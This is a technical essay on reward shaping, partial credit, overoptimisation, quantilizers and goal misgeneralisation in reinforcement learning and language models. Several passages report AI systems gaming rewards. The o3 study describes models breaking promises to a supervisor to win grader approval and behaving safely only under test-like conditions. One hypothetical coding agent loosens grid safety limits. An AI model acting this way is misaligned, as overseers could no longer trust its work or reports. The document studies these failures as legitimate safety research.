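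OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat that looped in a harbour instead of finishing its race. It hit the same three targets each time they reappeared and scored on average 20% more than human players. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the optimal policy. With a potential that depended only on the boat's position and no discounting, a full circle would have earned no net shaping reward, because the boat ends where it started. But this would not have been enough to make the boat finish, because the game gave no direct reward for progress around the course, and potential-based shaping can't create a reason to finish if the original reward contains none.

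### What the theorem leaves open

Ng and colleagues' theorem is about which policy is best, but training may end before the agent finds it. Müller and Kudenko tested what should be the ideal potential, the true value of each state under perfect play. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite one. With this potential, the shaping reward is zero for every optimal move and negative for every other move.

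The agent used Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward each action will bring. When these estimates all started at 1 or all at −1, the agent had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. With a starting value of 1, every untried move looked better than the moves it had tried, so it kept trying all of them. With −1, the first mediocre move it tried looked better than anything untried, so it repeated that move. A starting value of 0.01 worked well. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the shaping reward has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the initial Q-values, which helps explain this sensitivity. A bad choice of initial estimates can therefore cancel the benefit of shaping.

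Discounting can also penalize small steps forward. If γ is 0.99 and an agent raises the potential from 0.500 to 0.504, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.504 − 0.500, or about −0.001.

Group-based training has a more basic problem. If a developer gives each attempt one total reward, without discounting, and follows the zero-potential rule, the shaping rewards add up to the same amount for every attempt. A group of failures therefore still has no differences to learn from. Hu and colleagues deliberately break the rule for this reason. Their reward is 1 for passing, plus 0.25 times the progress made by the final state, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

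This changes the objective, but less than plain partial credit does. The safe plan would earn 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, while the ambitious plan would earn 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.53 on average. The safe plan would earn more only if the ambitious plan's chance of success fell below about 8%. Success rates that low are common at the start of training on long tasks, so training can still get stuck on the safe plan, though the risk is smaller than with plain partial credit.

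### Experiments with language models

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models with all-or-nothing rewards and with rubric rewards, and compared the results. *Rubrics as Rewards (2025)* defines a reward as a weighted combination of criteria, so an all-or-nothing reward is a rubric with one criterion.

Programming is a convenient test case because developers already check code with unit tests, which check individual behaviours. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward equal to the share of tests passed with a reward of 1 for passing them all and 0 otherwise. The experiments used three base models and two training algorithms, with 768 updates per run and 16 attempts per problem.

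In the main experiment, partial credit sped up learning at first, but the advantage faded. By the end, the model trained on partial credit solved 40.9% of test problems in one attempt, compared with 40.6% for the model trained on all-or-nothing credit. With 16 attempts per problem, training on partial credit gave worse results in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 percentage points. Starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing a third of the way through also made almost no difference.

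Li and colleagues looked for the reason in 392 problems where none of a group's programs passed every test. In one problem, the task was to produce a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries. One program multiplied all the entries together and then divided, which involved enormous numbers, and it passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another had a logical error and passed none, but its approach was right and it needed only a small repair. Partial credit rewards the first program and penalises the second. Li and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors and found that in 57.4% of the problems, training similarly encouraged a program with an unproductive approach and discouraged one that was nearly right.

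Shang and colleagues tested the stalling problem with instructions that contained two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. The model's initial probability of meeting each requirement is therefore a useful warning of stalling, but there were exceptions, including a case where partial credit quickly taught two very unequal requirements and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

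Longer tasks provide better evidence for partial credit. Hu and colleagues built training tasks backwards from a known correct solution, so they could measure progress at every stage without a human or a model judge. They trained a small model on these tasks with different rewards and tested it on computing and mathematics problems:

| Training reward | Mean partial score | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
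|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.25 | 6% |
| Pass/fail only | 0.25 | 6% |
| Pass/fail plus current progress at each turn | 0.29 | 6% |
| Pass/fail plus change in progress, compared across all turns | 0.28 | 6% |
| Pass/fail plus change in progress, compared turn by turn | 0.29 | 11% |

All three dense rewards raised the mean partial score, but only one led the model to solve more tasks. Even that gain is fragile because it may be only one additional task. The percentages fit a test set of 18 tasks, where 6% would be one task and 11% would be two.

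Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, found that training with an all-or-nothing reward could make a model worse. Their model handled simulated retail customers, and its partial-credit score before training was 0.522. Pass/fail training lowered the score to 0.484, while training on the share of correct database changes raised it to 0.563. A reward with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) did almost as well, at 0.560, which suggests that the reward mainly had to score some failures higher than others, and that finer distinctions mattered little.

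The score also depended on which actions received credit. It fell to 0.510 when Zhou and colleagues credited only the turns that changed the database. A successful exchange takes five to eight tool calls. Most of them look up the customer, the order and the product, which doesn't change the database but is necessary for the exchange.

These results conflict less with Li and colleagues' than they first appear to. Partial credit also helped early in Li and colleagues' main experiment, and Zhou and colleagues compared the rewards after a single training update, to keep everything else equal. A single update can't show whether the benefit lasts. *FLARE (2026)* reports a benefit after longer training. On all four benchmarks, coding agents trained with an added dense reward from a model judge beat agents trained only on pass/fail results.

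Dense rewards can also require a lot of computation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO? (2026)* tested a reward that scores each step of a solution by having the model continue from that step several times. These continuations made up 91% of the text the model generated. The reward did better than standard GRPO per training update, but ended 14.3 percentage points lower with the same amount of generated text and 7.8 points lower with the same training time. This result doesn't count against progress measures that ordinary code can compute quickly. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, each training step took 9.0 GPU-hours with their reward, compared with 16.7 with a pass/fail reward.

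A dense reward can stop tracking success during training. *RSPO (2026)* trained a shopping agent on a dense reward alone. The reward rose throughout training, but the agent's success rate rose at first and then fell.

On this evidence, partial credit is most useful when complete successes are too rare to learn from and the partial score measures real progress toward one, and least useful when the easiest way to earn it leads away from a complete solution. Open-ended writing and advice have no exact check, so developers may have no all-or-nothing reward to choose. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria (2026)*, a survey of rubrics, describes an approach that uses exact checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and reports that the mixture worked better than either alone.

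### Objectives that conflict

Meeting each objective only in part can also be the correct solution to the problem the developer set. Suppose a company wants summaries that are both short and complete, and the model can learn one of three policies. The first scores 1 for brevity and 0 for completeness, the second scores 0 for brevity and 1 for completeness, and the third scores 0.6 on both. If the reward weights the two objectives equally, the first two policies earn 0.5 each and the third earns 0.6. Perfect training therefore selects the third policy, which maximises neither objective. More data or computing time would not help, because this policy already earns the highest reward available.

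*PreciseCoder (2026)* shows such a trade-off in a model that repairs faulty programs. The model should make each program pass its tests without rewriting lines that were already fine. Precision is the share of the model's edits that were necessary, and recall is the share of the necessary edits that it made.

| Reward | Tasks passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% |
| ⅔ tests + ⅓ precision | 52.3% | 69.0% |
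| ⅔ tests + ⅓ recall | 57.2% | 52.2% |
| ⅔ tests + ⅓ precision and recall combined | 55.3% | 64.9% |

The model trained on tests alone changed 13.8 lines per task. Adding precision to the reward cut this to 2.6 but lowered the share of tasks passed by almost three percentage points. The last reward was best on neither measure, but it did better on both than training on tests alone. Some of the apparent conflict between the two measures therefore came from a badly chosen reward.

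The weights can be misleading, because equal weights let a score that varies between 0 and 100 dominate one that varies between 0 and 1. *AnchorCredit* (2026) describes a method called GDPO that puts each reward on a common scale within a group of attempts before combining them. Researchers can also keep the objectives separate. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) describes a reward that is a list of numbers, one for each objective. Someone still has to choose between policies when none is best for every objective.

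A weighted sum can also exclude the compromise the designer wanted. If the balanced summary policy scored 0.4 on both objectives instead of 0.6, it would earn 0.4 under any weights that add up to 1, while one of the extreme policies would always earn at least 0.5. Multiplying the two scores would select the balanced policy, since each extreme has a product of zero. But multiplication can also give worse results than a weighted sum. When *PreciseCoder* multiplied the test result by precision, the model passed 52.6% of tasks with 63.1% precision, both lower than with the best weighted sum in the table's last row.

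## Why are some systems built to stop short of the best score?

Training often leaves a system short of its objective by accident, but developers sometimes want a system to stop short. Searching for the best option can take more effort than the improvement is worth. The score is also usually a proxy for the intended objective, so maximizing it can make the real result worse.

### Settling for good enough

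The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in 1956 to describe how people decide when they can't work out the best option. They set a threshold, look through the options and take the first one that meets it. If nothing suitable turns up in a reasonable time, they lower the threshold and keep looking. For example, someone selling a car might take the first offer of at least €9,000, and lower that minimum if nobody has met it after a month.

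In *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021) state the threshold rule as a mathematical problem. Two players move a token around a graph, and each move adds to a running total that one player tries to keep low and the other tries to raise. Optimising means finding the lowest total the first player can guarantee, while satisficing means checking whether that player can guarantee a total below a limit, such as one set by a robot's battery life.

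Bansal and colleagues found that adapting the standard optimisation method to the satisficing problem saved no time. A different method was much faster, but it works only when the discount factor is a whole number. Its running time grows with the number of positions plus the number of moves, while the standard method's grows with their product. With 1,000 positions and 5,000 moves, that is roughly 6,000 steps instead of 5 million. Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that deliberately learn satisfactory behaviour because optimal behaviour takes more training data to learn.

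These savings would matter even if the score measured the objective perfectly. When it doesn't, there is a separate reason to stop short, which applies even if computing time and data are free.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Many language models learn from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which response they would prefer. Developers then train the language model using the reward model's scores as the reward. These scores are less reliable for responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, so developers often penalise the language model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this training.

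The usual measure of how far it has moved is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If P₀(y) is the reference model's probability of giving response y, and P(y) is the trained model's, then

KL(P, P₀) = Σ P(y) log[P(y)/P₀(y)]

This is zero if the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. Training then maximises

J(P) = Σ P(y) r(y) − β KL(P, P₀)

where r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

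P*(y) = P₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ P₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[P*(y)/P₀(y)] + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in J, the terms containing P₀ cancel, leaving

J(P) = β log Z − β KL(P, P*)

Only the last term depends on P, and it is zero when P equals P*. So P* is the best policy. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled.

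Suppose a good answer has a reference probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1, and the only other answer has a reward of 0. At β = 1, the good answer's weight is 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27 and the other's is 0.9, so a perfectly trained model gives the good answer about 23% of the time. At β = 0.25, the good answer's weight is 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46, and the model gives it about 86% of the time. In both cases, the model gets only part of the available reward on average. Always giving the good answer would get the full reward of 1, but the KL divergence from the reference would be log 10 ≈ 2.30. At β = 1, the reward minus the KL penalty would be −1.30, compared with 0.16 for the best policy.

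In this example the penalty only does harm, because the reward is correct. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculates a case where it helps. There are five possible outputs, and the proxy reward is roughly right about the common ones but badly wrong about two rare ones:

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
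| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The reference model's average true reward is 0.31. As the penalty weakens, output C becomes more common, and the true reward peaks at about 0.67 when β is about 0.16. By β = 0.05, D and E make up 80% of the outputs. The proxy reward has risen from 0.79 at the peak to 0.92, but the true reward has fallen to 0.40. With no penalty, the best policy for the proxy always produces E, which has a true reward of 0.10.

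### Overoptimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used scores from a large "gold" reward model as the ground truth instead. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's rankings of pairs of responses. They then optimised against the proxies with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

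Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

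Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the shift to unfamiliar responses. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, for instance, the model may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy alone can't explain the fall. With ordinary noise, some of the optimisation is wasted on responses the proxy overrates by chance, but the gold score should still rise whenever the proxy score does.

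Larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Developers still need a separate measure of quality, one that training doesn't optimise, to decide when to stop, because the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks.

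Some newer methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements used as a proxy for true quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the right stopping point depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learned from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of K from the reference, the gain in true reward is at most

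σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation. So the useful distance grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, and the achievable gain grows even more slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

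Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The gold scores again came from a model, and the experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a new policy, so the right stopping point in ordinary training with human ratings could be different.

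### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits how much more likely any action can become than it is under a trusted distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the designer starts with this distribution, which might be the actions people would take, weighted by how likely they are. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random according to the original weights. It imitates the trusted distribution when q = 1 and approaches the highest-scoring action in that distribution as q approaches zero.

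Suppose each action a also has a hidden cost c(a), never negative, that the score leaves out. Let D(a) be the action's probability in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. An action inside the top fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/q, and an action outside it has Q(a) = 0. If an action lies across the cutoff, only part of its probability counts, so its Q(a) is below D(a)/q. Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, and

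Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

So the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose people choose a disastrous action once in 1,000 decisions and it does 1,000 units of harm, for an average of 1 unit per decision. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it at most once in 100 decisions, so its average harm is at most 10 units. A maximiser might choose it every time, for an average of 1,000. The limit on the quantilizer's harm holds even if the designer doesn't know which action is disastrous.

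Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost can achieve a higher expected score. If a strategy gives any action a probability above D(a)/q, it breaks the limit in the case where that action carries all the hidden cost. A quantilizer achieves the best score within the limit by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

The KL penalty gives a similar guarantee when rewards are bounded. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no response becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before. That factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) comes even closer to a quantilizer by replacing each reward with its rank among the reference model's responses. At β = 0.1 only the top 23% of responses become more likely, and at β = 0.01 only the top 5%. Unlike a quantilizer, the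 method still leaves lower-ranked responses some probability.

The KL penalty can fail when rewards are unbounded. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces responses whose reward is overestimated by t with probability 1/t². Moving a small probability ε onto these responses adds about εt to the average reward but at most about 2ε log t to the KL divergence. For any fixed penalty weight, the gain exceeds the penalty when t is large enough. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, so the result is more relevant to future rewards than to those models. A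 quantilizer avoids the problem because it uses only the ranking of the scores, not their size.

### Extreme plans that are good enough

A satisficer can still do something extreme, because a threshold excludes only plans that score too low. An agent asked to make at least €1,000 on the stock market could choose a plan that also crashes the market. If the agent can't be sure which plans will succeed, it might choose the one most likely to reach the threshold, which would make it a maximiser of the probability of success. MIRI adds that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to get a satisfactory result.

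Quantilizers are a partial solution. If the trusted distribution gives "build a maximiser" a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. That can be up to 100 times the original probability, so the protection depends on the plan being very rare in the trusted distribution.

### Dependence on the base distribution

The bound is a multiple of the trusted distribution's own cost, so it offers little protection if ordinary behaviour already has a high cost. Wahi's second example has this problem. It scores the same five outputs with a different proxy, which gives 0.90 to output A, the most common and least useful. Optimising this proxy lowers the true reward from the first small step away from the reference model.

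Repeated decisions weaken the bound too. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that makes ten separate choices could make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. The designer can instead treat each complete plan as a single action, which keeps the factor at 10. But the trusted distribution must then cover whole plans, and the top tenth of people's plans may be only slightly better than average.

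The proof also assumes that the hidden effects are all harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee disappears if hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited. Among the things people do, rare actions with enormous benefits might balance rare actions with enormous harms, and a quantilizer could discard the beneficial actions while keeping the harmful ones. In that case, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

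Carey tested quantilizers on three games with faulty rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned its proxy reward for leaning forward, though the real aim was to stay up and move forward. In all three games, agents that maximised the proxy did badly on the real aim, and quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer did substantially better than simple imitation of human players only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including the only one to which the theoretical guarantee applied. These quantilizers learned from a limited sample of human play and only approximated the ideal, so the experiments are stronger evidence for limiting optimisation than for using quantilizers to do it.

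### The cost of restraint

Restraint can also prevent a system from finding unusually good solutions. This is a serious drawback when the score is accurate, as in the example where a strong penalty left the good answer at 23%. When the score is faulty, the system may lose only proxy reward. In Wahi's first example, weakening the penalty beyond the peak raised the proxy reward while destroying real value.

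*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a much stronger argument for restraint. Under its assumptions, if an objective is fixed in advance and depends only on outcomes, a sufficiently capable agent that fully optimises it does worse than an agent that knows nothing, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what is desirable. In the paper's hypothetical example, a coding agent is assigned to reduce power cuts on an electricity grid. Many power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.

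Marklund and colleagues also prove that a suitable proxy with the right amount of restraint can do better than no optimisation, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the proxy or the right amount of restraint. The catastrophe result depends on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the value of the others. Real preferences are probably more predictable, which would make a safe objective easier to specify.

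Better rewards can reduce the need for restraint. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model fine-tuned to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. Policies could maximise its reward without a KL penalty and without exploiting its errors, but this failed with the original reward model. Developers can also collect new human feedback during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up. They had not tested these assumptions.

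## What happens when the learned objective only overlaps with the intended one?

Even with a perfect reward, a developer can't be sure that the trained system will pursue it. Training adjusts the parameters according to the system's results, so the system can learn any aim that gives good results in training. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the learned objective and the training objective "only have to agree on the training data". In new situations, the system may therefore meet the intended objective only in part, or not at all.

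### Systems that search for their own answers

Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known account of how this could happen. A learning algorithm, which they call the base optimiser, searches for parameter settings that score well. It might find a network that also searches, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best, which they call a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". The network needs a standard for comparing plans, and no programmer writes it. That standard is the learned objective, and it is more than a convenient description of the network's behaviour because the network uses it to choose.

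Training might favour such a network because search is compact. A general procedure for solving mazes can take less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. But the procedure needs a goal, and behaviour in training may not show which goal it has. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent whose goal is light and an agent whose goal is pressing buttons will both press as often as they can, so training does not favour either goal.

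Hubinger and colleagues call a learned objective pseudo-aligned when it agrees with the training objective on past data but not everywhere. They describe three forms of pseudo-alignment.

In proxy alignment, the system pursues a goal that correlates with the training objective during training. A cleaning robot that aims to sweep dusty floors as often as possible will clean well until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. One that aims to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust will also clean well, until it discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant.

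In approximate alignment, the system has nearly the right objective but represents it imprecisely. For example, a robot's internal measure of cleanliness might match the reward except where the robot mistakes dark stains for dark tiles, so it would leave a few stains behind.

In suboptimality alignment, the system has the wrong aim but scores well because of its own mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that aims to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. It wrongly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt, so it keeps the room clean. If it learns that the dirt only moves into the bag, it has no reason to go on cleaning.

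Greater capability usually raises a system's score, but here it can lower it. A robot that aims to clean rooms but overlooks some of the dirt will clean better once it sees better. As the stuff-minimising robot's picture of the world improves, it gets better at pursuing its learned objective, and its score on the training objective falls. More time to plan can also lower the score. A system might begin with a simple strategy that happens to suit its developer, and later find a complicated one that serves its learned objective better but doesn't suit the developer at all. A high score before an upgrade therefore doesn't guarantee a high score afterwards.

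Most of this is still conjecture. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was no complete theory of what makes a system pseudo-aligned, and that the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers were very poorly understood. Their robot examples are thought experiments. They also point to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and produced people who may decide not to have children, but they don't expect this analogy to survive close scrutiny. Halberstadt (2021), in *The evaluation function of an AI is not its aim*, concludes more sceptically from the same analogy that a trained system may have no goals at all and just carry out habits that worked in the past.

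The vocabulary can hide this uncertainty. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that some researchers use "inner misalignment" for the whole gap between the best possible system and the trained one, even when the objective is perfectly specified. By that definition, an invoice reader trained on too few invoices is misaligned even if it has no aim.

### Skill without the intended aim

Experiments can test the weaker claim that a system's skills carry over to new situations while its apparent aim does not. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it can happen in a system that does no internal search. Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralisation only if the system could do the intended task in the new situation with only a little extra tuning, but its behaviour there fits a different goal that also fitted its behaviour in training.

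The CoinRun experiment described earlier comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They trained the agents on 100,000 generated levels, where reaching the coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any. The agents generally ignored the coin once it had been moved, but they still reached it more often than an agent that couldn't see it would by accident.

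To find out what the agent was heading for, the researchers made the wall at the right-hand end of the level permeable. The agent went straight through it in all 114 cases, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". But the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. Two components of the same agent had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

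Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, even though an agent that ignored the coin in those levels would lose at most 0.2 of its 10 points on average. This may not always be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that if situations that distinguish the two goals are rare enough, a system can earn nearly the best average reward and still pursue the wrong goal. The paper proposes minimising the largest expected regret instead, where regret is the gap between the best achievable expected score and the score obtained. An agent that misses a randomly placed coin has a regret of 10 in that level, however rare such levels are. The paper proves that this objective is robust to goal misgeneralisation, but the training process must still be able to produce levels that distinguish the goals.

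In other experiments, the agents met the intended objective to some degree. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, and opening each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

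Shah and colleagues found a similar habit in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten examples of sums with two unknown values, in which the computer asked for the unknowns and then answered. The model continued correctly when a new sum had one or three unknowns, but when there were none it asked redundant questions, such as "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2.

In another of their experiments, an agent's reward collapsed as it became more skilled. The agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster was always an improvement, so training didn't teach it to hold back. Once it became competent, it usually cut down every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to hold back. This resembles suboptimality alignment, though the experiment doesn't show that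 the agent had an internal objective.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation. The examples therefore show that it can happen, but provide little evidence of how often it does.

It is also hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that their own maze agents usually favoured shape instead.

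Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession. They then put each agent in mazes containing pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object it reached first. Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent, but they were. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

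1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents trained in two stages also kept some attraction to features of their first goal, even when those features were irrelevant to the second. If larger systems behave the same way, later training may add new goals without replacing earlier ones.

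### The grader as a proxy

Language models can learn an especially awkward proxy, the approval of the grader that scores them in training. A model that seeks good grades behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for grade-seeking in OpenAI's o3. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies coding jobs that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

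| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. When it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise in 91% of runs. If that belief were false, correcting it would make the model less honest. The robot that thinks it is destroying dirt shows the same pattern.

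These versions came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the percentages do not describe the released model. The strength of the trend also varied between tasks. But the method detected a deliberate change in another model, gpt-oss-120b. Højmark and colleagues compared the original model with an existing version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

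More varied training data fixed CoinRun because the reward itself distinguished the coin from the end of the level. When the reward is a grader's verdict, more varied data can't easily separate good work from work the grader approves of. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a related case in which a model learns to judge whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the model might learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both are optimal in training, but they differ on code designed to fool the engineer.

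Language models can also learn a simpler proxy for the intended objective. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment with deliberate loopholes, in which harmful and harmless requests were written in different styles. The models learned to rely on the style instead of any principle of safety, and behaved safely only in conditions that resembled a test. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites a finding that training on a variety of beneficial values had the side effect of making models more sycophantic.

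Developers can reward intermediate steps as well as the final answer, which exposes some errors earlier. However, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that the method detects an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long job.

### When the reward leaves something out

The objectives can also overlap only partially when the designer leaves something out of the reward. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine when this harms the user. In their model, the reward depends on only some of the attributes of the world that the user values. The user always prefers more of each attribute, but increasing any of them uses up limited resources. The agent increases the rewarded attributes until it can increase them no further.

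Suppose a video site values revenue and its users' well-being equally, so the true value is the sum of the two. Neither can fall below zero, and the squares of the two can add up to at most 100. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same constraint in an example with four attributes.) The reward counts only revenue, and the agent starts with revenue at 2.8 and well-being at 9.6:

| Revenue | Well-being | True value |
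|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The true value rises at first, because the site had neglected revenue, then falls below its starting level. Gaining the last 0.4 of revenue lowers well-being by 2.8. This is the same overoptimisation pattern, but here the reward measures revenue perfectly and omits well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could convert the excess into something that earns reward.

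In this example, the final value is still 71% of the best possible value, because well-being can't go below zero. The main theorem covers cases without such a floor. In those cases, optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes the true value below any level, however low, if two conditions hold. A large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

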